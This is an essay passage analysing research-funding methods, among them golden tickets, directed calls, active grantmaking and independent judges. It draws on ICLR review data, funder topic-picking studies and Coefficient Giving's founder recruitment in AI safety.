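Supporters of golden tickets believe that a lone enthusiast knows something that averaging a panel's scores loses. Wang tested this with papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes reviewers' scores for both accepted and rejected papers. He took 10,625 papers rejected between 2017 and 2024, excluding 2020, and asked which the conference should have added if it had had more room. He selected papers by different rules and compared their citations after two years, ranking each paper against others submitted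 the same year.

To measure lone support, he took the gap between a paper's two highest scores and adjusted it for the average score and the number of reviewers. Scores of 8, 3 and 3 have the same average as 5, 5 and 4, but only the first set has a lone enthusiast. The table shows the results when extra places equaled 10 percent of the papers accepted that year.

| Rule for choosing among rejected papers | Citation percentile compared with a lottery | 95% interval |
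|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement | +1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| Strongest lone support | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

The runners-up, which were the papers with the highest average scores, ranked 7.75 percentile points above the papers with the strongest support from a single reviewer. When Wang paired papers from the same year with the same average score and number of reviewers, those with at least one score above the acceptance threshold received almost the same number of citations as those without one.

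The study tests a rule based on reviewers' scores, not their use of real golden tickets. Reviewers might use a ticket on their favourite paper, which would be closer to choosing by the highest single score, and that rule did almost as well as choosing by the average. They might also know things their scores don't reflect. The results cover average citations, whereas supporters of golden tickets mainly hope for rare breakthroughs. Wang also couldn't find citation records for about 30 percent of the rejected papers.

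Citations are also a poor measure for a funder that wants to reduce crowding. Papers on little-studied genes received fewer citations than comparable papers on heavily studied ones, and a similar penalty in machine learning would make funding neglected topics look less effective than it was. Funding more runners-up may lead to more cited work, but it applies the panel's existing preferences to more projects.

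Evidence from real grants is limited. Wang describes a period when extra US government money let one NIH institute fund 165 projects below its usual cutoff. Their citation impact per dollar was statistically indistinguishable from that of 458 projects above the cutoff. The institute evidently turned down some decent projects in normal times, but the comparison doesn't show which topics they covered.

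### Can funders recognize a neglected topic early?

Directed calls depend on the funder's ability to choose the right topic. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, tested how often eight large research funders had backed biomedical topics that later grew quickly. For each year from 2017 to 2022, he listed candidate topics using only the information available on 30 June. A topic was a "champion" if its number of papers at least tripled from the year before the cutoff to three years after it, and reached at least 100. For the 2020 cutoff, for example, a topic with 40 papers in 2019 needed 120 in 2023. A topic was a "failure" if the number fell by at least 30 percent.

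He then searched grant titles and descriptions for the names of these topics and, for each funder, selected the topics named in the most grants each year, up to twenty.

| Funder | Champions | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| UKRI (UK) | 35.8% | 14.2% |
| European Commission | 35.8% | 10.0% |
| Chan Zuckerberg Initiative | 34.8% | 21.7% |
| Wellcome | 28.8% | 15.3% |
| ANR (France) | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| NSF | 25.8% | 16.7% |
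| NIH | 20.8% | 14.2% |
| Gates Foundation | 20.8% | 18.9% |
| Random choice from the same candidates | 22.3% | 12.6% |

Only UKRI and the European Commission were clearly better than chance at choosing champions. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's result rests on only 46 choices, and most of the champions among them belong to one family of topics. Gracia's detection software chose champions 70.8 percent of the time, but he developed it knowing which topics had grown, and his real forecasts can't be judged until 2029 and 2030.

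Funders had often paid for the successful topics early. Of 63 successful topics that the software picked, 56 had appeared in an NIH grant before the software first listed them, typically almost five years earlier. NIH found them largely because it funds so many topics, and an AI safety funder with a much smaller portfolio can't rely on that breadth.

The test doesn't measure how well funders choose neglected work, because a champion is any topic that became popular. Such a topic may have become crowded, and a valuable topic that stayed small doesn't count as a champion. A topic named in many grants may also have little room left to triple. Gracia has not checked the matches by hand, and one topic matched the name of a county. Still, the results are a reason to doubt any funder that is confident about which topics will become popular.

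### Recruiting founders in AI safety

No method of choosing between proposals can fund the AI safety projects that, as Luke Muehlhauser described, nobody applies to do. "Active grantmaking" is meant to fill this gap. In Muehlhauser's account, the funder works out what a missing project should look like, searches for a suitable founder, and then persuades that person to take the money and build it. The founder's strengths and views reshape the plan. He thinks this has worked very well at Coefficient Giving, but nobody has published a comparison with gaps that the funder left alone.

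In 2026, the funder launched Project Tailwind, which extends the search to the public. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* lists an open call for founders, talent scouts, a reward for referring successful founders, direct outreach, and pitch days run with other organizations. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, early grants of $200,000 to $2 million let founders test an idea for 9 to 18 months, and later ones can exceed $200 million.

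Some of these terms could reduce crowding. Applicants don't need to have set up an organization to get an early grant, so someone with an unusual idea can try it at little personal risk. The funder also strongly recommends that they first talk to people who may already be working on the same problem, and consider starting a team at an existing organization rather than founding a new one. But a founder with 9 months of funding may prefer an idea that shows results in 9 months. Whether slow projects continue will depend on what the funder accepts as progress when the first grant ends.

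Active grantmaking also makes the field more dependent on one funder's judgement. If Coefficient Giving is wrong about which projects are missing, it will recruit good founders to work on projects the field doesn't need. Its list of gaps includes more third-party auditors, so its recruiting may add to the cluster in evals.

### Too few grantmakers, or too few judges?

Searching for founders takes far more staff time per dollar than reviewing applications, and Coefficient Giving routinely ends hiring rounds with fewer new grantmakers than it planned. It can hire only a limited number of early-career people before it needs more experienced managers.

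The commenter who disputed this shortage under Coefficient Giving's recruiting post had sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund hires people from the AI safety community for a month or two to investigate applicants and distribute millions of dollars. The commenter argued that if that works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that most of his team's new staff time would probably go into strategy and active grantmaking, whereas nearly all of the fund's grants respond to applications. Temporary grantmakers could therefore relieve the shortage of people to review applications, but probably not the shortage of people to find founders.

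Coefficient Giving has also reduced the number of people who must actively approve a typical grant to two, the lead investigator and one other person. It approved $10 million for a new institute for mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation. Having fewer approvers may help unusual projects, since novel proposals at the Novo Nordisk Foundation were at a disadvantage only after a panel met. But if the two approvers share a blind spot, nobody else is there to notice it.

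Having several judges helps unusual proposals more if each judge can fund a proposal alone. Suppose an unusual proposal appeals to one judge in five, and judges form their opinions independently. A single judge would fund it 20 percent of the time. If a majority of five judges must agree, its chance drops to 6 percent, but if any one of the five can fund it, the chance rises to 67 percent. Weak proposals also benefit, because one that appeals to only one judge in ten would still get money 41 percent of the time. On Manifund, for example, people with their own grant budgets decide independently. The benefit shrinks if the judges are friends who have heard the same opinions about what the field needs.

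### Which remedy suits which cause?

The table gives the likely effect of each arrangement for each possible reason that newcomers cluster. These effects are predictions based on the models and on evidence from other fields.

| Cause of clustering | Directed calls and active grantmaking | Longer, more tolerant grants | Partial lotteries and golden tickets | Several independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
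| Informational cascade | Can break it, if the funder publishes its reasons | Little effect | Little effect on what people propose | Little effect on what people propose |
| Career rewards and selection by visible results | Attract some people while the money lasts | Most likely to help | Little effect | Help if some judges value slow work |
| Funder caution | Help if the funder really wants unusual work | Help if the funder renews grants after failures | Help unusual proposals that already exist | Help if each can fund alone |
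| Founders expect rejection | Most likely to help | Help a little, by making a grant more attractive | Help if founders know their chances have improved | Help if founders know where to apply |
| One funder's mistaken priorities | May make things worse | Little effect | Limit the damage if the funder lets unusual work into the draw | Most likely to help |
| Shared training | Help if the search goes beyond the usual programs | Little effect | Little effect | Help if the judges have different backgrounds |

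If newcomers cluster because the work is valuable, all of these remedies can be harmful. In the planner's arrangement of the six-team example, four teams work in niche A and two in B. A funding call that moved one team from A to B would lose 10.3 in A and gain only 8.8 in B.

Nobody has yet tested whether any of these arrangements changes which niches new AI safety organizations enter. Azoulay and Li recommend that funders evaluate their methods with randomized experiments, and the shortage of grantmakers would make one fairly easy to run. Coefficient Giving has dozens of missing projects in mind and too few staff to pursue them all at once, so it could choose at random which to work on first. If it started with 20 of 40 projects and left the rest for a year, it could compare how many new organizations appeared in each group. It should also ask the founders what they would have worked on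 otherwise, in case the search had drawn them away from other neglected topics.
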